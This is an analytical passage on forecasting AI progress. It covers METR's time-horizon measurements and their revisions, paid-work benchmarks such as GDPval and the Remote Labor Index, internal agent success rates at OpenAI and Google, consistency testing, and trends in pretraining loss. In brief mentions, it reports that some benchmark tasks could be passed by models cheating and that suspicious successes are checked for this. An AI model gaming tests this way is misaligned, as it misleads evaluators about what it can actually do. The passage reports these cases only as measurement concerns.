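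The choice of success rate can change a forecast by more than a year. If horizons double every seven months, the example model's successors will need about 16 months to reach 80% on four-hour tasks. A forecaster should probably use 50% when failures are easy to spot and retry, and a higher rate when nobody will check the work. But very high rates are hard to measure. The same model's 99% horizon would be only about 70 seconds, so METR would need many more very short tasks to estimate it, and a single broken task could distort the result.

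A 50% success rate is also an average, and a model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length clearly has a large effect on whether the model succeeds.

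The horizons on METR's chart always measure how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Seven years of doubling

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Across the frontier models in this period, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Like ECI scores, the horizons are calculated without using release dates, so the steady growth is not built into the method.

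The team trusted this growth rate more than any single model's horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy one-hour tasks, every model's horizon will be too long, but the growth from one model to the next will be about right.

In January 2026, METR replaced the suite with a set of 228 tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed another 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that models could pass by cheating. The estimates below are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

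| Model | First suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Each new estimate lies inside the old interval, but the old model's horizon fell and the newer ones' rose, which makes the trend steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time shortened by a fifth, from 165 days to 131, when METR revised its own suite, even though the growth rate is supposedly the more reliable half of the result. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and concedes that it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The long-run doubling time stayed at about 196 days, but mostly because METR could not retest the earliest models and reused their old estimates.

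### Running out of long tasks

A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but the longest tasks in the suite limit its accuracy, because estimating it means finding the task length at which a model starts to fail more often than it succeeds. Version 1.1 of METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of them and estimated the other 26.

Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to the limit of what the task suite could measure in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 131 days, the ends of that interval are almost 16 months of progress apart. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, though only four reliably.

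Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, exceeded the range that METR's tasks could measure reliably. METR put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks, and the chart then did not change for months. The ECI was not interrupted in this way, because Epoch AI can add a harder test whenever someone publishes one, whereas METR has to find or write long tasks and then establish how long they take people.

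Timing three people on one 160-hour task would take 480 hours of skilled labor, and thirty such tasks would take 14,400 hours, nearly six times as many as the entire original study. *BRIDGE* (2026) objects that METR's approach requires a separate human study for every benchmark, and proposes predicting human times from AI models' results instead. This would take much less labor, but it would give up some of the independence that makes human time attractive, since the difficulty ratings would again come from the models being tested.

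Running the models is slow too. METR makes six attempts per task, for a total of more than a thousand runs, and people check suspicious successes for cheating. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some releases. In August 2026, its page still listed no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

METR published its next large update on November 20, 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The update's doubling time of 3.6 months is about half the original figure and matches the 109 days that the first suite gave for models since 2024, though whether growth sped up that year is a separate dispute.

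The difference between the two rates matters more for a forecast than almost any error in today's horizon. Start from 16 hours, the top of the old range:

| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | about 160 hours |
| 7 months | 1.7 | about 52 hours |

Kwa and colleagues chose a month of work, about 167 hours, as a milestone because they could not rule out that AI with a one-month horizon would transform society, and because new employees typically start to be useful after about a month. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a one-month horizon would take a year at the faster rate and nearly two years at the slower rate.

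A month-long task may not simply be a harder version of an hour-long one. Cotra observes that several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. But a company would normally divide a month of software work among different people. At the extreme, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. But if this worked even partly, a forecaster who waited for a measured horizon of a year would be waiting for the wrong signal. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need.

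METR already excludes the most artificial cases. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### How far to trust the human times

The human times contain several errors, all of which carry over to the horizon. Of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 succeeded, and METR ignores the failures when it calculates a task's length. A task that half the contractors gave up on therefore looks easier than it was. Kwa and colleagues knew this, but left the failures out because their payment scheme encouraged people to guess or quit early and move on to another task. When they calculated the contractors' 50% horizon the same way as the models', it was only about an hour and a half, even though the contractors were paid for up to eight hours per task. They considered that figure artificially low.

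The November 2026 LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and task lengths that METR had estimated. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

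If every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too short by the same factor, so the growth between models and the doubling time don't change. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 131 days per doubling, which is a tolerable error in a forecast that reaches several years ahead.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger contractors had worked on the harder tasks. If they had, the long tasks would take an average professional longer than METR's figures, its estimates of recent models' horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter. Suppose the measured horizon grew from 4 minutes to 8 hours, which is 6.9 doublings, but the 8-hour tasks should count as 16 hours. The horizon would then have doubled 7.9 times over the same period, and a doubling time of 131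 days would become 114 days.

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time t a human needs to complete it, so each doubling of t adds the same amount of difficulty. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve f(log₂ t), the same for all 26 models in the data, and estimated its shape from the results, requiring only that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer.

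The curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the models than a two-minute one, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curve also predicted held-out results better than a straight line did.

Part of the flat stretch may come from time people spend reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which lengthens a task without making it harder. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time this way.

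Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so the trend since 2023 begins inside the flat stretch, where a small improvement in a model could double its horizon several times. Growth since horizons passed half an hour is probably a better guide to future growth, though it leaves fewer models to fit. Forecasters also cannot assume that the curve stays straight for tasks that take weeks or months, because 29% of the tasks in version 1.1 had no valid human time, including most of the long ones.

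### Whether the tasks resemble real work

A program can score every task in the first two suites, which is not true of much professional work. Developers also find it easiest to train models on tasks that can be scored this way. Kwa and colleagues list other differences. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents and rarely limit resources. A single mistake rarely causes failure, and nothing in the environment changes unless the model changes it.

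The team ran three checks on whether these differences matter. In one, they applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, where engineers had estimated how long each problem would take. The horizon again grew exponentially, but it doubled about every 70 days. They suspected that the estimates were the cause, because they seemed too short for the easiest problems. OpenAI later found faults in the benchmark, so this check is now weak evidence.

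As another check, they scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, scarce resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at about the same pace on both. This is the best evidence that the doubling time applies beyond tidy problems, but it is limited because none of the tasks were very messy. They averaged 3.2 points out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas the researchers thought writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

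The remaining check used real work from METR's own software. Three models and several contractors attempted a few recent problems, and the code's maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. The sample is tiny, but the result changes how a forecaster should read the whole scale, because work that takes a newcomer eight hours might take someone who knows the project between 27 minutes and an hour and a half.

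METR describes its horizons in terms of how long tasks would take a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project. It warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate jobs, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from different starting levels. It also found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program tests it.

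Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons measured inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart. If the gap is constant, it would only move the forecast date later, as an error in the human times does, but a widening gap would undermine the forecast. METR's early checks could easily have missed a widening gap because they used short, fairly clean tasks.

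METR's November 2026 update partly answers the objection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's own capability index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon. An index of this general type can include tasks that nobody has timed, which is useful once tasks take weeks.

The update also covers AI research tasks that depend on judgment. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

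Two tasks are a small sample, and usefulness is a matter of opinion. Still, designing a good evaluation is an ordinary part of AI research, the occupation METR's suite is supposed to represent. If models keep getting better at long programming tasks but lag behind at choosing what to build or test, researchers will still have to make those choices, which could become the bottleneck. A forecast based only on the coding horizon would then give too early a date for the automation of AI research.

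## Testing paid work and observing real use

METR's tasks represent parts of one occupation. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will affect accounting, architecture or video production needs evidence from those fields. Researchers can collect jobs that customers paid for and test whether AI does them as well as the people who were hired, or they can observe what happens when people give their own work to AI.

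Economic forecasts based on paid work or real use need fewer assumptions than those based on exams. Forecasters who use a capability index have to guess how test scores relate to useful output. A paid job comes with a customer, a price and a professional's finished product for comparison. If AI can do 40% of a fair sample of such jobs, forecasters can draw conclusions about the market those jobs came from without a theory of general ability. Records of use are closer still to the economy because they include the vague instructions, missing files and changes of plan that test designers usually remove. Unlike tests, they also show whether people choose to use AI.

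The drawback for forecasting is that paid-work benchmarks are new and expensive to grade, and private companies own most of the records.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. OpenAI favored occupations with high total pay and mostly digital work, such as lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs. The benchmark has 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all, and OpenAI has released 220 of them. A typical task includes reference files and requires a document, spreadsheet or slide deck that would take a professional about seven hours to make.

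Another expert in the same occupation then compares the model's work with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. A model whose work was indistinguishable from a professional's would therefore score only a little above 50%. If experts called 10% of the comparisons ties, for example, it would win 45% and score 55%. A higher score would mean that the model beats professionals more often than it loses to them, which is different from being able to do their tasks.

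The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues describe progress as roughly linear, but that trend can't continue indefinitely because scores can't exceed 100%.

GDPval's main strength is that its tasks cover most of the activities that official statistics list for these occupations. Kan and colleagues' objection to building benchmarks around GDP applies directly to GDPval, though the objection is weaker if the aim is to forecast the economy as it now is. A more serious problem is that each task comes with a complete brief. Models did better when the brief contained more context, and in ordinary office work somebody has to find that context first. A high score therefore shows that AI can carry out an assignment once a professional has defined it.

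### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, samples freelance work instead. It includes 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as product designs, architectural drawings, animations, games and data analyses. The average project took a person about 29 hours and cost about $630, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. The researchers left out work that requires talking to the client, since an agent working alone could not do it.

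The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Most failures were obvious, such as files that would not open, videos far shorter than the client had asked for, or amateurish work.

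GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared within about a month of each other. Both compare AI with professionals, but the best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are longer and depend much more on images, sound and three-dimensional models, while GDPval focuses more on office documents. A forecast of "the automation of remote work" based on one benchmark would have been very different from a forecast based on the other.

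The automation rate also counts every project equally, whatever it cost. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, or 99 projects. If all 99 came from the cheaper half of the sample, where no project cost more than $200, they would account for at most 13% of the sample's total cost. The true share is probably higher. A forecast of revenue or wages should use the share of total cost, not the share of projects.

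### What two scores a year apart can support

The score of 41.3% comes from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, and the model ran at high effort. The same announcement gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rise from six projects to 99 is too large to be due to chance. If the 240 projects are treated as a random sample of similar freelance work, the 95% intervals are roughly 1 to 5% for the old score and 35 to 48% for the new one.

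The rate of progress is another matter. Two points fit any simple curve perfectly, so they give no help in choosing between curves:

| Curve through both scores | Score in November 2027 | Date it reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gain in percentage points | 80% | November 2027 |
| Constant gain in logits | 95% | May 2027 |
| Constant multiplication | above 100% | February 2027 |

The bottom row becomes impossible within a few months. The logit curve is the most sensible of the three because it stays between the floor and ceiling, but its forecast is still fragile. If the true starting rate was 1% or 5% instead of 2.5%, the forecast date for reaching 80% would move by about a month either way. The last data point matters more than the starting rate. The same curve drawn through Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, would have reached 80% in about October 2027. Adding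 one new model two months later moved that date five months earlier.

It is also unclear whether the same curve would reach 80%. The remaining projects may be difficult in a different way, and evaluators might reject some good work over taste, which would keep the maximum below 100%.

The series still refutes the forecast that agents would remain near zero on freelance projects through 2026. It also gives a lower bound on capability, since agents have now produced acceptable work on about two-fifths of these projects. It can't show whether progress is accelerating, because that requires at least three well-spaced data points, and preferably many more.

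### How OpenAI and Google measure their own agents

Evaluators who use records of real use don't need to collect test projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) studies the tasks that the company's research staff give to coding agents. OpenAI took a random 2% sample of conversations from January to July 2026 and grouped the tasks by how long each would probably take a person. An AI classifier then judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI dropped the cases where the outcome was uncertain.

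Success rates generally rose, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

In November the company published a follow-up under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), with a revised method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates of success without any human intervention:

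| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These measurements differ from METR's in several ways. Nobody timed a person doing the tasks, so the lengths are estimates. Nobody checked in advance that each task was possible. And a task counts as a failure here if a researcher stepped in with one sentence of advice, even if the agent saved hours of work.

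Google's figure comes from the October 2026 model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The accompanying safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development inside the company, although agents are taking over some components while people remain involved.

### Naam's comparison

Naam compared these internal figures with the horizons that forecasters had inferred from benchmarks. METR's chart had stopped at 16 hours, so some forecasters estimated longer horizons from the relationship between horizons and ECI scores. For the models that the companies were using, the inferred horizon at 80% success was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the strongest model of September 2026, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal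 horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam thinks this is because benchmarks favor clear-cut problems, which a program can grade, over messy real work. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, citing OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success, which rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

A constant gap would only push back the dates in a forecast based on METR's trend. A 33-fold gap is five doublings. That would take about 22 months at the 131-day doubling time METR found for models since 2023, or nearly three years at its original estimate of seven months.

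Whether the gap is really growing matters more, and the table of OpenAI's success rates allows a rough check. METR's curve, fitted to the two groups of tasks with each group's midpoint as its length, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's figure and has hardly changed since March. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, with a doubling time of five months, which isn't much slower than METR's 131 days. So the claim of a widening gap depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The 80% values are also extrapolations here, since both groups contain tasks many times longer than 16 minutes, and a small change in either success rate would change them a lot.

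### Three objections and how far they go

Naam lists three criticisms of the comparison. One is that the ECI may be a poor way to estimate time horizons. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year and one doubling every 131 days, five points correspond to one doubling, so modest errors in the ECI matter, but they can't account for most of the gap. A factor of 33 would require an error of 25 points, and the whole 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 was less than seven points wide. METR's direct measurements also suggest a large gap. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 12 hours at 50% success, which implies two to three hours at 80%, still 10 to 15 times OpenAI's internal figure for later in the year.

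Another objection, which has some support, is that Anthropic may be well ahead of the two companies in the comparison. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. METR also found that benchmark progress at Anthropic had reached 1.9 times its historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase.

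But Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% are not on the same scale. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and counts work that agents do under supervision, whereas OpenAI counts only tasks that agents finish without help. Anthropic would need a lead of more than a year and a half to remove a gap of 33 times, and tests given to both companies' models show a much smaller lead, if any. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI. Claude Fable 5.2 has a larger advantage over GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index, but it amounts to three or four months at the index's recent pace. Anthropic's strongest internal evidence might show a large enough lead, but Anthropic had METR redact much of it, and Naam reasonably complains that outsiders can't check.

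The objection about impossible tasks is the most damaging. Researchers ask agents to fix bugs that turn out not to exist, or to use data they don't have permission to read. METR's tasks exclude most such cases, because METR bases a task's length on people who completed it. A small share of impossible requests has a large effect at high success rates. Take the example model from METR's method, with a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes, and suppose that some requests fail whatever their length:

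| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 hours | 48 minutes |
| 10% | 3.1 hours | 22 minutes |
| 15% | 2.7 hours | 10 minutes |
| 20% | 2.2 hours | none |

If 15% of requests are impossible, the 80% horizon falls by a factor of five and the 50% horizon by only a third. If 20% are impossible, the model can't reach 80% success, however short the task. Impossible requests would also help to explain why OpenAI's 80% horizon barely grew while its 50% horizon more than doubled. A fair comparison would have skilled people attempt a sample of the same requests and count the ones they couldn't do either.

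A further difference in units could be as important. METR measures its horizons by how long tasks take people new to the code, who in its small check took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's systems, this difference alone could reduce the factor of 33 to between 2 and 7. Naam's numbers would then still be a good reason not to read METR's chart, as many people do, as a forecast of what agents can do for experienced staff, but they would be weaker evidence that models are worse at real work than at tests.

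### When users change what they ask for

Observed success rates depend on the requests as well as the models. People learn which jobs an agent handles well and stop giving it the others, which raises the success rate without any improvement in the agent. They also request harder tasks as models improve, which lowers the rate. OpenAI found that its staff delegated longer and higher-level tasks over the course of 2026, and EconoTimes reports the company's caution that, because of such changes, the success rates don't isolate gains in capability.

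Sorting by length only partly solves this. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write code for running and serving models. If 70% of researchers' requests were for monitoring and 30% were for writing this code, the overall success rate would be 63%. If researchers reversed those proportions because they trusted the agents with more programming, the rate would fall to 41% even though the agents hadn't changed.

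OpenAI's figures could be biased in either direction. The Rundown AI points out that better choices about what to delegate could explain some of the rise from 23% to 46%. But researchers could equally have given the agents harder work of the same length, in which case the figures understate the models' improvement.

A company could turn its record of use into a benchmark by keeping a fixed sample of past requests, with the files as they stood at the time, and running every new model on it. The benchmark would gradually become outdated as the work changed. A forecaster would therefore want both the fixed sample, to measure the models, and the live record, to see what people now trust them with. The amount of use can't replace either. OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI, but researchers also complained of "AI slop" and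 poor research judgment.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model that can do a task may not do it reliably, and the gap between 50% and 80% horizons is one example of this. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this problem at Google with 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers chose questions that at least one AI model had already failed, then wrote close variants of each to make 136 families of four. They kept a family only if at least three of four people solved its original question.

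Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers then calculated the chance that four answers drawn from those six would include at least one right answer, and the chance that all four would be right. If c of the six are right, the chance that all four are right is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Right answers out of six | Average accuracy | At least one of four right | All four right |
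|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

A family's reliability score is the product of the last column across its four questions, so a model has to get all 16 answers right, four per question. One mistake in 24 attempts lowers average accuracy only to 96% but cuts the family's reliability score to 33%.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
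|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

All five models could get at least one of the 16 answers right in nearly every family, so a test that required only one correct answer would barely distinguish the best model from the weakest. Requiring consistently correct answers keeps an easy test informative for longer, though the top score is already close to the maximum.

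The failure rates don't carry over to ordinary requests, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed. The test also has no human score for consistency. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, and if their errors were independent, they would answer 16 in a row correctly only about 21% of the time. Their errors are probably more systematic than that, but the test doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people.

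On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it sometimes did. A customer can fix the inconsistent answers by trying again, if someone can recognize a good answer, but trying again doesn't help with the rest. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high lifted its reliability from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Forecasters therefore have reason to expect slower gains from extra computing on the drawings, designs and videos that fill the Remote Labor Index than on office documents. Newer models can still improve quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 right in only 49.7% of families, 24 points below its successor.

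Reliability affects how soon a capability has economic effects, because someone has to pay for checking. Suppose a client tries an agent on every freelance project and hires a person whenever the result is poor. If the agent costs almost nothing, this saves money only when checking costs less than the freelancer's fee multiplied by the agent's success rate. Checking had to cost less than 2.5% of the fee when the success rate was 2.5%, but it can cost up to about 41% at a success rate of 41.3%, which makes the arrangement worthwhile for many more projects. To save the cost of checking as well, the client would have to know in advance which projects the agent will get wrong. Kelly and colleagues found that this is hard even for simple questions. When one of the top 12 models made errors in a group of four similar questions, it usually made errors on only one and answered the other three correctly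 every time.

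## Tracking training loss instead of test scores

People have to write or collect exams, timed tasks and freelance projects, and replace them once models have mastered them. Training loss, a model's average error in predicting text piece by piece, requires only text that the model hasn't seen, and developers already compute it throughout training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a measure that AI companies could share. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers progress on this kind of prediction "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI".

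Developers first train a language model to predict a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Later stages include reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Pachocki thinks the techniques for particular skills, which can look from outside like the source of AI progress, mostly harness intelligence that the base model already gained by learning to predict. If so, forecasters should track the quality of the base model, and test scores are a late and noisy sign of it.

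Pachocki also wants companies to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that no company would cross until it could better understand and monitor its models.

### A small example

Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, a base model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With invented probabilities for two models, it goes like this:

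| Next token | Weaker model | Loss | Stronger model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 10% | 2.30 | 12% | 2.12 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.51 |
| chocolate | 5% | 3.00 | 10% | 2.30 |
| Average | | 2.00 | | 1.64 |

The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average over all tokens is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to that average, here 7.4 for the weaker model and 5.2 for the stronger one. The weaker model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

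Good prediction is equivalent to good compression, because a program can give short codes to tokens with high predicted probability. A token with predicted probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A million tokens take up about 164 kilobytes at a loss of 0.91 nats per token, and about 144 kilobytes at 0.80.

### Breadth, precision and the distant limit

Each token works as a small test question that nobody had to write. Predicting the next line of a program may require knowledge of the programming language, what the function is for, and which mistake the programmer is about to correct. The loss also gives partial credit, which is the main reason it changes smoothly. If both example models gave another word a higher probability than "chocolate", both would score zero on a pass-or-fail test, but the loss would still reflect the rise from 5% to 10%.

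Large samples are also easy to obtain. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 1.5 and are roughly independent, the standard error of the average loss is 0.015 with 10,000 tokens and 0.0015 with a million. Comparisons between two models are even more precise, since both tend to have high losses on the same tokens.

The loss has a lower limit because some text is unpredictable even in principle. For example, a programmer may choose freely between two equally good names for a variable. Nobody knows this limit for a given text, but its value affects how a forecaster should read a trend. Suppose the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.80. Models have removed 27% of the avoidable error if the limit is 0.5, but 52% if it is 0.7.

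The choice of text used to measure loss also matters. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) observes that researchers usually report one figure for a single held-out collection, even though it mixes many kinds of language. The benchmark instead measures how well models fit 546 separate domains. OpenAI's published figures come from a fixed set of code from the company's own codebase. Because this code is private, models are less likely to have seen it already, but it is much narrower than one would expect from the argument that loss is a broad measure.

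### Why scores were harder to predict than loss

Developers have long been able to forecast loss from small training runs. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, according to its 2023 technical report on the model. Scores on particular tasks were much less predictable.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) traced the difficulty to how researchers score multiple-choice tests. The study covered five families of models and twelve such tests. A score begins as the log-probability of the right answer, which improves fairly predictably with scale. Researchers then convert it to a probability, divide by the total probability of the listed options, and mark the question right or wrong. These steps weakened the relationship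 with scale, mostly once the wrong options entered the calculation. The example below, again with invented numbers, follows one question through three models of increasing size.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 6% | 12% | 24% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong answer | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Loss on the right answer | 2.81 | 2.12 | 1.43 |
| Marked correct | yes | no | yes |

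The loss on the right answer falls by the same amount each time, but the mark changes from right to wrong and back. To predict the mark, a forecaster would also have to predict how much probability each model assigns to particular wrong answers, and the loss on ordinary text contains little information about that.

Averaging over many questions and tests removes much of this noise. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models' average benchmark scores rose almost linearly with how well they compressed text. This strongly supported loss as a general measure, but the study appeared in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to reinforcement learning.

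### OpenAI's loss from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's series starts at about 0.99 with GPT-3.5, drops to about 0.91 with GPT-4, and falls below 0.8 by November 2026. The geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next token therefore rises from 37% to 40%, and then to at least 45%.

Most of the recent fall in loss happened within a year. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the 13 models for METR and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

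The factor of seven is a rough estimate. METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). One reason is that the loss didn't fall steadily before the break. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

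### What could explain the break

The steep line might continue or get even steeper if AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, as Cotra argues they have at Anthropic. But a company that had fallen behind on pretraining could produce the same break by catching up.

gw (2026) makes the case for catching up in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had struggled for about two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated, and used computing power it previously couldn't use. gw calls this the explanation to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

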